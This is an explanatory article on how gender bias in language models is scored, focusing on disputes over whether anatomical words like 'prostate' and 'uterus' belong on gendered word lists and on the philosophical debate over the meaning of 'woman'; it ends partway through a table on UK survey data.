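# Measuring gender bias in language models when the link between sex and gender is disputed

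## Sex, gender and how bias in a language model is scored

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model handles people, or words about people, according to gender. Research on it has grown steadily since about 2015, and by mid-2021 *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) had reviewed 304 papers. A typical test checks whether a model links "nurse" with "she" and "pilot" with "he". Test designers must decide how an unbiased model would answer before they can score such links. Most of them reason that a job title alone should not determine the pronoun, but they disagree about words for parts of the body, and this disagreement changes the scores they report.

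The sentence "The person who has a prostate is ..." follows a template used in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025), an audit of sixteen models. A model could complete it with "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" or many other words, and readers will disagree about which completion an unbiased model should give the highest probability. Some will say "a man" and treat any other preference as a mistake about anatomy. Others will object that some people with prostates are women or nonbinary, and that a model which gives those completions almost no probability has learned a prejudice from its training text.

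### How a sentence becomes a number

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every word that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities are conditional, meaning that they depend on the preceding text. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model splits "nonbinary" into three tokens, the probability of the whole word is the product of three probabilities. A long or rare word is therefore usually less probable than a short, common one, regardless of meaning.

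To compare two completions, researchers often use the log-probability ratio, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after "The person who has a prostate is" a model gives "a man" a probability of 0.20 and "a woman" 0.02. In natural logarithms the ratio is

log 0.20 − log 0.02 = log 10 ≈ 2.3

Two equally probable completions would give a score of 0, and swapping the two figures would give −2.3. The logarithm also keeps very small probabilities comparable, since 0.0002 and 0.00002 also give 2.3. A variant holds the completion fixed and changes the context. If "a woman" has a probability of 0.30 after "The person who has a uterus is" and 0.02 after the prostate sentence, the score is log 15, or about 2.7. Both probabilities are for the same words, so the effects of length and rarity largely cancel out. Hafner and colleagues calculated both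 kinds of score.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) used a similar log-odds ratio, but its scores come only from base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions. Tuned models assigned negligible probability to the relevant words at the point of measurement. This limits the method in practice, because most people use tuned models.

Other tests work on word embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a word and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a reader who has never met the word "difficult" could guess its meaning because it appears near the same words as "hard". To measure gender, a researcher picks seed words such as "he" and "she", draws an axis from one group to the other, and scores any other word by its cosine similarity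 to that axis. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to 12 models and uses the seed words, not the average of the vocabulary, to set the zero point. The method therefore requires researchers to decide which words are masculine and which are feminine before they measure anything.

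### Bodies, identities and words

Sex characteristics are the bodily traits that people use to classify one another as male or female, such as chromosomes, gonads, genitals and hormone levels. Intersex people have traits that do not match the usual criteria for either sex. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. Nonbinary people have a gender identity that does not fit neatly into "man" or "woman". Social gender covers the roles, jobs, dress and manners that a society expects of men and women. A patient who hears that a nurse is coming and pictures a woman is relying on social gender.

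These definitions don't settle what the words "man" and "woman" mean. Someone can accept all of them and still hold that "woman" refers to a kind of body, that it refers to an identity, or that its use varies with the occasion.

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2020) distinguishes several kinds of linguistic gender to study software that works out which words in a text refer to the same person. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that determine agreement, as in French but not, on the usual account, in English. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as with "mother" or "Mrs". It doesn't require an actual person. In "Every son loves his parents", the word "son" makes "his" natural even though no particular son is meant. Referential gender arises when a word such as "she" refers to an actual person. Any of these can differ from a person's social gender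 or identity. For example, some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

"Prostate" is hard to classify under this scheme. The word has no grammatical gender in English and, unlike "mother", names an organ rather than a person. Any association it has with "he" depends on a belief about who has prostates.

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018), a study of software that guesses gender from photographs, describes that belief in the form most later papers cite. In this folk understanding, gender is binary (everyone is a man or a woman), immutable (nobody changes category) and physiological (the body determines the category). In Cao and Daumé's linguistic version, there are two genders, assigned at birth and unchangeable, and gendered words correspond to them perfectly. The prostate sentence involves a narrower assumption, the folk mapping, which holds that people with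 male sex characteristics are men and people with female ones are women, with no exceptions and no change. An answer is folk-consistent if it agrees with this mapping.

Keyes rejects the folk model, as do Cao and Daumé. They argue that it leaves out intersex, transgender and nonbinary people and leads to misgendering, which means referring to a person with gendered words that do not match their gender identity. Calling the model "folk" already implies some of that criticism. Someone can defend folk-consistent answers without believing the strict form of the model. They may think only that exceptions to the mapping are rare enough for a test to rely on it.

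Many researchers have not said which of these things they measure. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers in two batches. In the first batch of 126, the methods of 118 papers (94%) allowed only for men and women, and 62 papers (49%) never clearly defined gender. In the newer batch of 50, the counts were 41 (82%) and 24 (48%). Many papers conflated sex characteristics, social gender and linguistic gender. Some recent work is more careful. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) states that it measures the social category a model attributes to a writer, not sex, and therefore avoids the words "female" and "male".

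### The baseline

Every bias score is a distance from a baseline, the pattern of answers that the test counts as unbiased. Return to the invented figures for the prostate sentence. If "a man" and "a woman" are the only completions under consideration, probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02 amount to shares of 91% and 9%. Against a baseline of an even split, the model is 41 percentage points out. Against the folk mapping, which gives "a man" everything, it is 9 points out. An engineer who retrained the model to split its answers evenly would see the first score fall to zero and the second rise to 50. (An even split is only one way to write down the idea that the usual link is a bias. A gentler test might ask only that "a woman" remain a live possibility.)

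The same is true of published scores. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as deviation from whatever distribution the user of a model wants. They estimated how models divide professions between male and female words, and compared the result with a 50-50 split and with United States labour statistics, in which, for example, dental assistants are 8% male and 92% female. Their score is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows the models before any attempt to correct them. BERT-base is an older model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, and the two Llama models predict the next word.

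| Model | Professions | Score against a 50-50 split | Score against labour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | all | 0.0004 | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | all | 0.0008 | 0.118 |
| BERT-base | all | 0.096 | 0.136 |
| BERT-base | male-dominated | 0.046 | 0.270 |
| BERT-base | female-dominated | 0.164 | 0.040 |

The Llama models are almost perfectly unbiased by one standard and clearly biased by the other. The bias in BERT-base lies mostly in jobs that women dominate when measured against an even split, but mostly in jobs that men dominate when measured against the labour statistics. A team trying to repair BERT-base would therefore start with different jobs depending on the baseline it used.

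Researchers give different reasons for the baselines they pick. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) openly adopts a 50-50 split, partly because no true distribution of emotions by gender exists to use instead. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares models with labour statistics but treats the statistics as a reference point, not a target, which leaves open how far a good model should be from them.

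An answer key also acts as a baseline. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a benchmark that separates "factual" gender from stereotype. Completing "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she" counts as knowledge, whereas completing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" counts as a stereotype. They treat first names as factual, so "she" is the expected completion for "Mary". They acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be inaccurate, but do so because other researchers do. A designer who wanted to add "the person with a prostate" to such a key would have to classify it as factual or stereotypical.

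### Construct validity and the three views

Many baselines will yield a score, so the choice of baseline needs a separate justification. Social scientists assess such choices by construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work in psychology. Jacobs and Wallach introduced it to the study of fairness in computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They distinguish a construct, such as socioeconomic status, from its operationalisation, such as an income figure, and argue that much harm comes from a mismatch between the two. The mismatch is often large in language model testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that present benchmarks, and more than half of those benchmarks used a contested definition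 or none, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

Tests of gender bias often disagree with each other even when the question of anatomy is set aside. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models alike. For bias tests, the correlations were often near zero or negative. Rankings on the gender part of a benchmark also resembled rankings on its race part more than they resembled rankings on the gender parts of other benchmarks, so a test's design seems to have affected the rankings more than its subject did. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for 16 reward models, which grade other models' answers. Six of them showed no measurable gender lean on WinoGender, but three of those six significantly preferred gender stereotypes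 on StereoSet. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, because "gender bias" may cover several different things.

The prostate sentence has this difficulty in a concentrated form. A high log-probability ratio for "a man" might come from roughly accurate statistics about who has prostates, from a rule that admits no exceptions, or from the way people happen to write English, and the number is the same in each case. Researchers who have to choose a baseline for it fall into three camps:

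- On the **baseline view**, the folk mapping is correct, or correct enough, for a bias metric to treat folk-consistent answers as unbiased.
- On the **bias view**, which Hafner and colleagues hold, a model's adherence to the folk mapping is itself a gender bias, and tests should measure it as one.
- On the **purpose-relative view**, no single baseline is correct, because gender, like fairness, is a concept people dispute partly over values, and each metric must therefore state its purpose and the concept of gender it uses.

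## How anatomical words came to be treated as correctly gendered

The baseline view entered research on gender bias with the field's first widely used metric. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues set out to measure stereotypes in a word embedding and then remove them. They had to separate words with a stereotyped gender, such as "nurse", from words whose gender is part of their meaning, such as "queen". They put "uterus" and "prostate" in the second group, and other researchers later reused their list.

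The embedding came from word2vec, which Google had trained on news articles, and it represented each word by 300 numbers. Embeddings of this kind can solve analogies by subtraction. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so the embedding completes "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that a search engine using the embedding to rank computer science students' web pages could put John's page above Mary's when the two pages differed only in the name.

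### The gender direction

The researchers first looked for a direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender. They took ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. Subtracting one word from the other in each pair gave ten arrows, which pointed in similar but not identical directions, partly because words have several uses ("man" can also be an exclamation or a verb). The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to reduce the ten arrows to a single one, *g*, that accounted for most of the variation among them.

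None of the ten pairs names a body part. They are mainly pronouns and words for family members, so *g* largely reflects how journalists use gendered language. "Female–male" is the only pair that people commonly use for bodies, and the method treats it as another sample of the same thing as "she–he".

To check the pairs, the researchers asked crowd workers in the United States for words that are gendered by definition, then tested how well each pair sorted those words by gender. "Herself–himself" sorted 93% of them correctly and "Mary–John" 75%. Before the workers began, the instructions gave them "penis", along with "dude", "menswear" and "king", as examples of words "definitionally associated with males".

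### Gender-specific and gender-neutral words

As the paper acknowledges, Ben Schmidt had independently proposed removing gender from an embedding altogether in 2015. His method is simpler because it doesn't require deciding which words should stay gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep the link between "queen" and "female", so they needed a list of words to exempt.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" uses a list of 218 gender-specific entries and counts every word outside it as gender-neutral. To make the list, the researchers looked up the 26,377 common words and phrases in their filtered vocabulary in WordNet, a dictionary database. They kept any word whose definition contained "female", "male", "woman", "man", "girl", "boy" or one of eight family terms such as "wife" and "brother". From the hundreds that remained, they selected by hand the ones that seemed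 clearly gender-specific. Most are words such as "he", "aunt" and "congresswoman", and a few are surprising ("deer", "barbershop", "feminism"). The list also contains "prostate", "penis", "sperm", "semen", "testosterone", "prostate cancer", "uterus", "womb", "vagina", "estrogen", "menopause" and "ovarian cancer".

The search terms mix words for sex with words for social categories, so a definition that assigns an organ to females has the same effect as one that calls an aunt a woman. Both "uterus" and "aunt" therefore keep their positions on an axis built mainly from pronouns and family terms. A dictionary can correctly define the uterus as an organ of the female body without settling whether "uterus" belongs with "she". Grouping "uterus" with "she" also requires the folk mapping's assumption that people with female bodies are women, and the paper gives no separate argument for it.

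An appendix describes the choice of words as "partly subjective". It gives exceptions for three words: "beard", because some women have beards; "estrogen", because men have small amounts of the hormone; and "rabbi", because some Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis. Only "beard" and "estrogen" are among the 218 words. None of the exceptions concerns transgender people, and the same passage says that only women breastfeed.

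The appendix also gives a rule for hard cases, which is to call a word neutral when in doubt. The researchers applied it to clothing, reasoning that people of every gender wear any given garment. The same reasoning would make "beard" neutral. For "prostate", the result depends on what "woman" means. If "woman" refers to a gender identity, some women have prostates and the rule makes the word neutral. If it refers to a female body, there is hardly any doubt that "prostate" is gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not discuss which meaning to use, although they wrote that the list should ideally suit the application.

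The researchers used the 218 words to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into groups. It searched the rest of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases and brought the total to 6,449 gender-specific entries. When the researchers weighted gender-specific words and other words equally, the classifier sorted about 95% of test words correctly. Its F-score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of true cases it found, was only 0.63 out of 1. A classifier trained on a list that includes organs and hormones will also tend to pick out similar words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues supply a shorter extended list, with 1,441 entries, in their public code, *Debiaswe*.

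### DirectBias

With a direction and a list of neutral words, the researchers could define a score:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here N is the set of words that should be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over every word w in the set. The vertical bars around the cosine remove its sign, so leans towards "he" and "she" count equally and cannot cancel out. The exponent c sets the strictness. At c = 0 any lean counts as 1, however small, and at c = 1 each word counts in proportion to its lean. With c = 1, the news embedding scored 0.08 on 327 occupation words.

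An invented example shows how the score depends on the list. Suppose N contains two occupation words with cosines of 0.10 and 0.06 (ignoring signs). DirectBias is then

(0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08

Now suppose that a critic moves "uterus", with a cosine of 0.30, and "prostate", with 0.34, into the neutral list. The score becomes

(0.10 + 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.34) / 4 = 0.20

The embedding is the same in both cases, but its measured bias is two and a half times as high. Raising c to 2 gives more weight to strong leans, and the same change to the list multiplies the score by about eight, from 0.0068 to 0.0548.

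The effect is smaller when the list is longer. If the critic added the same two invented values to a list of 327 occupations that average 0.08, the score would rise only to about 0.081. Classifying "uterus" differently would therefore hardly have changed the published figure. The classification matters far more in a short test, in a test about bodies, and in the next stage of the method, which changes words one at a time.

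### Neutralise and equalise

The first operation, neutralise, removes the part of each neutral word that lies along *g*. The algorithm applies it to "nurse" but not to "uterus". If a word has length 1 and a cosine of 0.30, subtracting its gender component leaves an arrow of length √(1 − 0.30²), or about 0.954, at right angles to *g*, so its cosine is now 0. Dividing by 0.954 restores the length to 1.

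The second operation, equalise, works on pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Neutralising "babysit" is not enough to place it halfway between them, because the two words also differ in ways that *g* does not capture. Equalise gives both words the same average position outside the gender direction and places them at equal and opposite positions along it, so that every neutral word is equally far from both. The drawback is that equalising also erases differences in usage, such as that English has the phrase "to grandfather a regulation" but not "to grandmother a regulation". A softer version of the algorithm kept more of the original distances but removed less of the bias.

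Neutralising every word in N reduces DirectBias for that list to zero by construction, so a zero is weak evidence that the bias has gone. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) report Gonen and Goldberg's criticism that words with similar stereotypes still cluster together after neutralisation. DirectBias also cannot detect a mistake in the list, because it is calculated without the exempt words.

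Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used a second test with human judges. They had the embedding generate 150 pairs of words related as "she" is to "he", and asked ten crowd workers about each pair. For 29 of the pairs (19%), at least half the workers said the pair was stereotyped. After the embedding was neutralised and equalised, the figure fell to 6%, while scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. A selection of the ratings shows how the workers judged words for the body.

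| Analogy (she–he) | Workers who called it appropriate, of 10 | Workers who called it stereotyped, of 10 | When the embedding produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse–surgeon | 1 | 9 | before debiasing only |
| ovarian cancer–prostate cancer | 10 | 0 | before and after |
| vagina–penis | 10 | 0 | before and after |
| estrogen–testosterone | 9 | 2 | before and after |
| breast–prostate | 9 | 1 | before debiasing only |
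| colon–prostate | 6 | 0 | after debiasing only |

The paper presents the cancer analogy as a success, because the algorithm removed stereotypes while preserving an appropriate association. The algorithm had no opportunity to remove it, however, since both cancers were on the exempt list. The workers' agreement is independent evidence of a sort, but the questionnaire had shown them "penis : man :: vagina : woman" as a model of an appropriate analogy. Their ratings show that the list matched ordinary opinion among people who had just read that example. (How much authority such opinion should have is a separate dispute.)

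The last two rows of the table show an odd side effect of exempting only some anatomical words. "Breast" is not one of the 218 words, so the algorithm neutralised it, while "prostate" kept its lean towards "he". The embedding then produced "colon" as the feminine counterpart of "prostate", and six workers accepted it. The result neither follows the folk mapping of body parts to genders nor rejects it.

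Devinney and colleagues object to the cancer analogy on two grounds. It leaves out people whose organs and pronouns do not match in the expected way. It also treats ovaries and prostates as two versions of one organ, just as "king" and "queen" are two versions of one rank, although the organs and their diseases are not equivalent. Someone who fully accepts the folk mapping could still agree with the second objection.

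### How the lists spread

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues built the distinction into training. They thought Bolukbasi and colleagues' method removed too much, because gender information is essential in fields such as medicine and social science. Their embedding, GN-GloVe, represents each word as a list of numbers. They reserved one of these numbers for gender and designed the training to keep gender out of the rest. They used WordNet definitions to classify words as male by definition, female by definition, or neutral.

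Training then minimises a sum of three terms. The first makes the embedding reflect which words occur together, as in any embedding of this type. The second pushes the male-definition and female-definition words towards opposite ends of the reserved number. The third penalises any lean along the gender direction in the remaining numbers of neutral words. According to Devinney and colleagues, the two definition lists include "uterus", "penis", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer". Bolukbasi and colleagues left such words where training on news articles had put them, whereas GN-GloVe is trained to move them further apart.

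The tests of GN-GloVe rewarded the same distinction. In one, the embedding had to choose the best match for "he–she" from four word pairs: a definitional pair such as "waiter–waitress", a stereotyped pair such as "doctor–nurse", and two unrelated pairs. GN-GloVe chose the definitional pair 97.7% of the time, against 80.2% for an ordinary embedding and 84.1% for one debiased by the 2016 method. In a program that matches pronouns to people, it also reduced the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 30.2 points to 20.5. Both results show that GN-GloVe handles jobs better, but neither is evidence about "uterus", because neither depends on whether that word belongs on a definition list.

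Zhao and colleagues published their seed words with their code, *gn glove*, and Devinney and colleagues found several later papers that used the lists to calculate the gender of other words. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) uses a filtered version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' list to decide "what words are correctly gendered and which should be neutral". This version includes "prostate", "uterus", "vagina" and "testosterone", and the paper describes its contents as "dictionary defined gendered words". That description doesn't mention the selection by hand or the exceptions in the original appendix.

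Even work on the other side of the dispute has drawn on the 2016 list. *MisgenderMender* (2024), a project to detect and correct misgendering, used it as the starting point for a table of feminine, masculine and neutral equivalents. The researchers kept only single words and asked GPT-4 to supply missing counterparts and neutral terms. They used the list for a different purpose, finding and replacing gendered words, and having it ready-made saved them work.

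### "He gave birth"

The same assumption appears in writing about another technique, gender-swapping. To stop a model from learning that doctors are men, researchers copy the training text, replace each gendered word with its counterpart, and train on both versions. "He" and "she" then appear equally often in every context. Without exceptions, the method turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth".

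Sun and colleagues called the swapped sentence "nonsensical" and attributed the example to a 2018 paper on Bollywood scripts. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) cited Sun and colleagues and called "He gives birth" meaningless. In *The Gap on GAP*, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020) listed "men giving birth" among the "biologically or historically inaccurate facts" that swapping could introduce.

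Devinney and colleagues reply that the sentence is unlikely but not meaningless, since some trans men and other people who use "he" give birth. They do not defend every swap, because calling Queen Elizabeth II "he", for example, would misgender a real person.

"Meaningless" is the hardest of these descriptions to defend, because a reader who thinks that only women can give birth must understand the sentence to call it false. "Inaccurate" is a claim about the world, and its truth depends on whether "men" refers to bodies or to identities. Kocijan and colleagues make a related point elsewhere in the paper when they note that their test data record a pronoun's gender, which can differ from the person's gender, for example when a writer misgenders someone.

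The technical arguments in these papers do not depend on the disputed descriptions. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that gender-swapping assumes the rest of a sentence is statistically independent of its gendered words. Sentences about childbirth violate that assumption on any view of what "he" means, because people write about giving birth far more often with "she". Kocijan and colleagues wanted to correct a set of 2,000 Wikipedia passages for testing pronoun resolution. The passages with feminine pronouns were harder because they contained more names on average (6.30 against 5.55), so even a program that guessed at random looked biased against women. Kocijan and colleagues weighted the passages differently so that random guessing scored as unbiased. They could have argued for weighting over swapping using only the example of historical figures.

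Researchers still treat childbirth as a special case. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) has a language model change the gender of people in stories from an online forum where users ask who was at fault in a quarrel, and gives it a separate rule for "biological states like pregnancy". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead swaps a fixed list of words, such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he", so that advice to a female patient becomes advice to a male one. Such a swap changes the pronoun but leaves any organ mentioned in the sentence unchanged.

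### How common the assumption was

Two surveys indicate how common these habits were in the field. For one of them, Cao and Daumé drew a random sample of about 150 papers that mention "gender" from the main archive of research on language processing. Of the 84 papers for which the question arose, 92.8% assumed that social gender is binary. Of 74 papers, 94.5% assumed that it never changes, most often because they looked up names in a database or took a person's current gender to be the gender in that person's old posts. Only 11.1% of the 27 papers that dealt with both linguistic and social gender distinguished the two. The sample included two of Daumé's earlier papers, which also made strong binary assumptions.

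The survey by Devinney and colleagues supports this. Across its two batches, 159 papers, or 90% of the total, used binary methods. The share was lower in the second batch (82%, against 94% in the first), which suggests a change, but the batches are not strictly comparable. The first came from the bibliographies of two earlier papers, and the second was a random sample of 50 papers from a keyword search in September 2021.

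A method can be binary without following the folk mapping. A test that recognises only "he" and "she" excludes nonbinary people, but it can still treat a trans woman as a woman. Devinney and colleagues make this point and add that including "uterus" in a word list removes that possibility. They applied a narrower label, "essentialist", to papers that conflate gender with bodies or assume a fundamental difference between men and women. These were 12 papers in the first batch and one in the second, or 7% of the total. Neither survey counted the papers whose word lists contain anatomical terms, so the number could be anywhere between a few explicit cases and the large majority of papers that never raised the question.

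The surveyed papers offer some clues about why the practice lasted. One team wrote that it assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets", and another that it was following the literature. About a fifth of the papers in the first batch, and a third in the second, acknowledged that gender is not binary but used binary methods. A shared word list makes results comparable across papers, and a researcher who removes "uterus" from it loses some of that comparability.

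## The case for treating the usual link between sex and gender as the correct baseline

The researchers who reused word lists containing "uterus" rarely argued that the word belongs with "she", and few critics of gender-bias research in AI have argued directly for the baseline view. The fuller arguments come from philosophers who ask what a woman is and from researchers who want surveys to record sex consistently. Applying those arguments to a bias metric requires a further argument, which can fail even when the original one succeeds.

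A defender of the baseline view can appeal to the meaning of "woman", the quality of data on sex, or the neutrality people expect of a technical test. These appeals don't depend on one another. For example, a doctor who wants accurate records of patients' sex may have no opinion about how to define "woman".

### What "woman" means

If "woman" means "adult human female", a model that completes a sentence about a uterus with "a woman" has only learned what the words mean. In *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020), the philosopher Byrne defends the similar claim that someone is a woman if and only if they are an adult human female. He intends the equivalence to hold in every possible situation, including imaginary ones, but allows that it may be only a very good approximation. He doesn't claim that the two expressions are synonyms. His main target is the common view among philosophers of gender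 that "woman" names a social category, as "wife" and "firefighter" do.

Byrne offers six arguments and thinks the one from vocabulary may be the most compelling. English has "doe", "sow", "hen" and "mare" for adult females of other species, and hardly anyone doubts that these are biological words. People have at least as much use for such a word for humans. "Woman" is the only candidate in English, and its translations are the best candidates in other languages. Anyone who denies that "woman" is equivalent to "adult human female" has to explain why nearly every language lacks a word for adult human females.

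Several of Byrne's other arguments rely on cases. Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent common ancestor of all living people through the maternal line, lived more than 100,000 years ago. Nobody knows what social role she had or how she saw herself, yet people know that she was a woman. Someone who sees that a newborn baby is female knows that the baby is a girl without learning anything about her upbringing, and "girl" and "woman" are presumably the same kind of category. In Eléonore Pourriat's short film *Majorité Opprimée* (2010), males push the pushchairs and females harass them in the street, but the males are still men. The writer Norah Vincent disguised herself as a man to find out how men live, and remained a woman throughout. Byrne also points out that speakers often swap "woman" and "female" for style. His example is the trans writer Julia Serano, who describes her childhood wish sometimes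 as being a girl and sometimes as being female.

The remaining argument is that dictionaries define a woman as an adult human female. Byrne calls this weak on its own, because some nineteenth-century dictionaries defined a soldier as a man engaged in military service, although their compilers surely knew that women had fought. A definition can record a useful generalization without stating a necessary truth. Byrne still thinks lexicographers would be making a strange blunder if they defined a social category by a bodily trait.

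The soldier example matters for the word lists because Bolukbasi and colleagues found their candidates by searching dictionary definitions for words such as "man". If they had searched a nineteenth-century dictionary, "soldier" would have been a candidate for the gender-specific list, and only their selection by hand could have kept it off. A dictionary therefore gives some evidence about how people use a word, but a researcher still has to decide which parts of the definition are essential.

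In *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, Dembroff replies that Byrne is looking for one meaning of a word that has several. Merriam-Webster lists six senses of "woman". Newspapers, laws and schools often use the word for people whom Byrne would exclude. Dembroff cites, for example, a 2019 *New York Times* article on the US government's rollback of transgender rights, which said that at least 22 transgender people had been killed that year and described nearly all of them as black women. Dembroff accuses Byrne of choosing the usage that suits his thesis and dismissing the rest.

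In *Gender Muddle*, Byrne (2021) answers that the first of Merriam-Webster's six senses of "woman" is "an adult female person" and that Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary had much the same definition. He also argues that varied usage doesn't prove varied meaning. Some readers would call the sentence in the *New York Times* false, and the natural explanation is that they disagree with the journalist about who is a woman. Linguists have tests for multiple meanings, and Dembroff applied none of them. Byrne adds that if "woman" does have many senses, one of them is presumably "adult human female", and his thesis is true in that sense.

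That last reply helps Byrne more than it helps a benchmark designer. The sentence "The person who has a prostate is ..." contains nothing to show which sense of "woman" is in play. If the word has two ordinary senses, a key that accepts only one of them will mark some true sentences as errors. Byrne's cases don't rule this out, because a philosopher who thinks that "woman" has both a bodily and a social sense can accept what he says about Mitochondrial Eve and Norah Vincent. The vocabulary argument also shows at most that English needs a word for adult human females. The same word could have a second use. (Byrne doubts that it does, partly because such an ambiguity would cause constant misunderstanding.)

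### Intersex and trans people as counterexamples

The philosopher Natalie Stoljar argued in 1995 that some people are neither male nor female, so "woman" cannot refer simply to female humans. Byrne responds with an invented condition. People who have it lack sex chromosomes, ovaries and testes, but they look and behave like females from birth, and doctors rarely notice anything unusual. He thinks they are not female by any reasonable standard, which makes them a harder case for his view than any real condition.

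If these people are women because of their biology, then "woman" is still a biological category, and the definition needs only a small extra clause. If they are women because of their appearance and social role, then a trans woman who is male would be a woman because of her role. But the example gives no reason to deny that every adult human male is a man, so she would also be a man because of her sex, and almost nobody accepts that she is both. Alternatively, these people may not be women, although others should treat them as women and call them women.

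This third option is awkward for the baseline view because a bias metric scores the words a model uses for people, and Byrne accepts here that it can be right to call someone a woman who, by his definition, is not one. This concession separates the question of who is a woman from the question of what to call someone, so a person could accept Byrne's whole thesis and still want a model to use "she" for someone outside his definition. Dembroff thinks the concession also undercuts Byrne's reliance on ordinary language as evidence.

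Trans people are the more serious counterexample. If trans women are women but not female, the equivalence is false. Byrne accepts that they are not female but denies that they are women. He objects that philosophers usually assume they are women without argument, although many feminist writers have rejected that claim and trans women themselves disagree about it. The counterexample requires that trans women are women and that they are not female, but some trans women also say that they are female. If their testimony supports the first claim, it also casts doubt on the second.

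Heartsilver (2021), in *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"*, argues that Byrne's arguments give no reason to doubt that trans women are women. Byrne (2022), in *The Female of the Species*, defends his position against Heartsilver's objections. One side is more confident that trans women are women than it is of any definition, while the other trusts the definition of women as adult human females because it explains many cases that have nothing to do with trans people. A benchmark designer who starts from either position has taken a side in this dispute.

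### From a definition to an answer key

Even if Byrne is right, his thesis only connects "woman" with "adult human female", so a designer needs a further premise to get from "uterus" to "female". Byrne notes that some women lack female reproductive organs because of surgery or a condition they were born with. A girl with a uterus is also not a woman, because she is not an adult. The thesis doesn't cover pronouns either. Speakers usually use "she" for people they call women, but they can also choose a pronoun out of courtesy, as drag performers' friends do.

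The missing premise is most doubtful where sex characteristics conflict. Dembroff quotes the anthropologist Katrina Karkazis on scientists who looked for one trait that would settle everyone's sex. When they tried gonads, they had to classify some women as men because they had testes, even though their bodies were otherwise typically female, so the scientists moved on to other traits. Dembroff concludes that there is no single, stable way to divide bodies into male and female, and that social interests influence which traits people count.

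Byrne replies that these were changes in what people believed about sex, not in sex itself. Likewise, sports authorities who decide who may compete as female are making a rule for fair competition, not discovering who is female. He argues that even if biologists had no theoretical use for "female", that would not make it a social category, just as "tree" and "bug" are not social categories even though biologists have little use for them.

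His reply defends the category "female" but not a rule that infers a person's sex from one organ. A benchmark that always pairs "testes" with "man" would misclassify the women in Karkazis's example, and Byrne's thesis doesn't require that pairing. The definitional argument therefore supports a more cautious answer key than the one in the word lists. Such a key could pair "female adult" with "woman" and treat "uterus" as strong evidence that someone is female, which a model should weigh against any other information it has about the person.

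### Sex as a variable that research needs

The argument from data quality avoids most of this dispute about definitions. Its most detailed statement is the *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (Sullivan, 2025), which the UK government commissioned in 2024. Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, led a team that examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and data collection policies. She concluded that "sex" no longer has a stable meaning in British data and that researchers have lost information as a result. The summary of her findings doesn't mention language models.

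Part of the evidence is a count of questions in more than 500 surveys and questionnaires from the UK Data Service, a national research archive.

| Period | Asks about sex | Asks about sex but calls it "gender" | Asks about identity but calls it "gender" | Asks about gender identity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 46 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
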